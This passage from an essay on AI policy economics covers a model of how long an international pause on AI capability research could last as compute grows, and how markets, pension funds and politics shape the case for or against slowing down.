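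Gan's formula gives a rough idea of what customers would gain and lose from a slowdown. In it, the value of a lab's services rises with the square root of the product of model quality and customer compute. If customers get 2.7 times as much compute, the services become about 1.6 times as valuable. Customers come out ahead until the models they would otherwise have had are more than 2.7 times as good on the formula's quality scale. A short slowdown could therefore benefit customers, but a long one probably would not. More copies of a model that can't run a month-long project are of little use to a customer who needs that done.

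### Why continued building can weaken an agreement

Shifting compute from research to serving customers gives the industry a reason to keep building data centers during a slowdown. But chips that serve customers can usually run research too, so every new data center also makes an agreement to slow down easier to break.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) analyzes two rival countries that both pause capability research. Each can monitor the other, at a cost, and restart its own research if it discovers cheating. The agreement lasts only while each country has enough time to respond before the other's secret advance succeeds.

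In the main example, one country starts six months behind. About four fifths of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this help fades as it catches up, so it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. If both countries' compute doubles every six months during the pause, a secret advance begun after two years would take only 5.74 months, even though neither country's AI has improved.

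Monitoring has to be more intensive when there is less time to respond, so it costs more. At some point it costs more than a country gains from the agreement. In the example, that happens 18.9 months into the pause, when the time needed to catch up falls below 6.89 months.

| Terms of the agreement | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
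| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |

The dates depend on assumed values for the gains from cooperation and the cost of monitoring, so they are not predictions. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because it depends only on the assumption that more compute speeds up research. In the same model, if compute grew half as fast, the agreement in the main example would last more than twice as long.

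A limit on new chips would therefore make an agreement last longer, but it would do more financial damage than a limit on research alone. Nvidia and the neoclouds need others to keep building, whereas a lab that shifts its existing chips from research to serving customers can keep its revenue. A slowdown that frightened investors could unintentionally have some of the same effect as a chip limit, because companies that couldn't raise money would buy fewer chips.

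Amodei's preferred global agreement is less demanding than Gan's pause. He thinks the most feasible deal would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, and that a "speed limit" on self-improving AI would be much harder to achieve. Countries would gain less from cheating on a speed limit than on a pause, because they would still be advancing slowly. But the compute available for cheating would grow as it would under a pause.

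### Growth, pensions and politics

Governments also have reason to fear a slowdown, because the hyperscalers' spending is now large even compared with total American investment. Digital Journal's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) reports that optimism about AI was the main reason share prices had risen over the previous year, despite the war with Iran and higher energy prices. Pension funds that track share indexes automatically own the large AI companies, so a fall in AI shares can reduce the retirement savings of workers who have never used AI.

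Government financial support for the AI industry would expose taxpayers to more of the industry's losses. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could help finance the company's chips, but later said that OpenAI was not seeking one. Sacks, then a White House AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout. A government that had guaranteed the loans would have a direct financial reason to oppose a pause.

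Policy can move markets. In early November 2026, Taiwan's main share index fell by a record 3,737.67 points. The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) links the fall to uncertainty about American policy on data centers after the midterm elections. A record in points means less than a record in percentage terms, because the same percentage fall is more points when an index is high. Explanations for a single day's trading are often guesses. Still, Taiwan makes many of the world's AI chips, so its investors had good reason to care about rules on American data centers.

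It is harder to show that markets changed policy. President Trump rejected the September warnings, calling fears of an AI takeover "a hoax" and describing a conspiracy "against AI and Data Centers" that only China was happy about, according to The News International. His answer favored investors in the buildout, but the reasons he gave were that the danger was not real and that America had to beat China. His administration had also supported fast AI development before shares fell. Nothing he said shows that he would have taken the warnings more seriously if less money had been at stake.

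Other politicians, by contrast, saw the political risk in doing too little. Berkowitz reports that data centers were unpopular and that, seven weeks before the midterms, legislators were urging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep Congress in session to deal with AI.

The clearest sign that financial exposure affected a decision is OpenAI's choice not to sell shares to the public in 2026. Altman said in September that the company would wait because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. He evidently thought public shareholders would make that work harder, although weak markets would also have been a reason to wait. Anthropic sold shares to the public two months later.

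For governments, better evidence would come from legislators' votes. Researchers could compare legislators whose districts gained large data centers with similar legislators whose districts did not, and see whether the first group became less likely to vote for limits on AI. They would have to allow for the possibility that companies build where politicians already welcome them.
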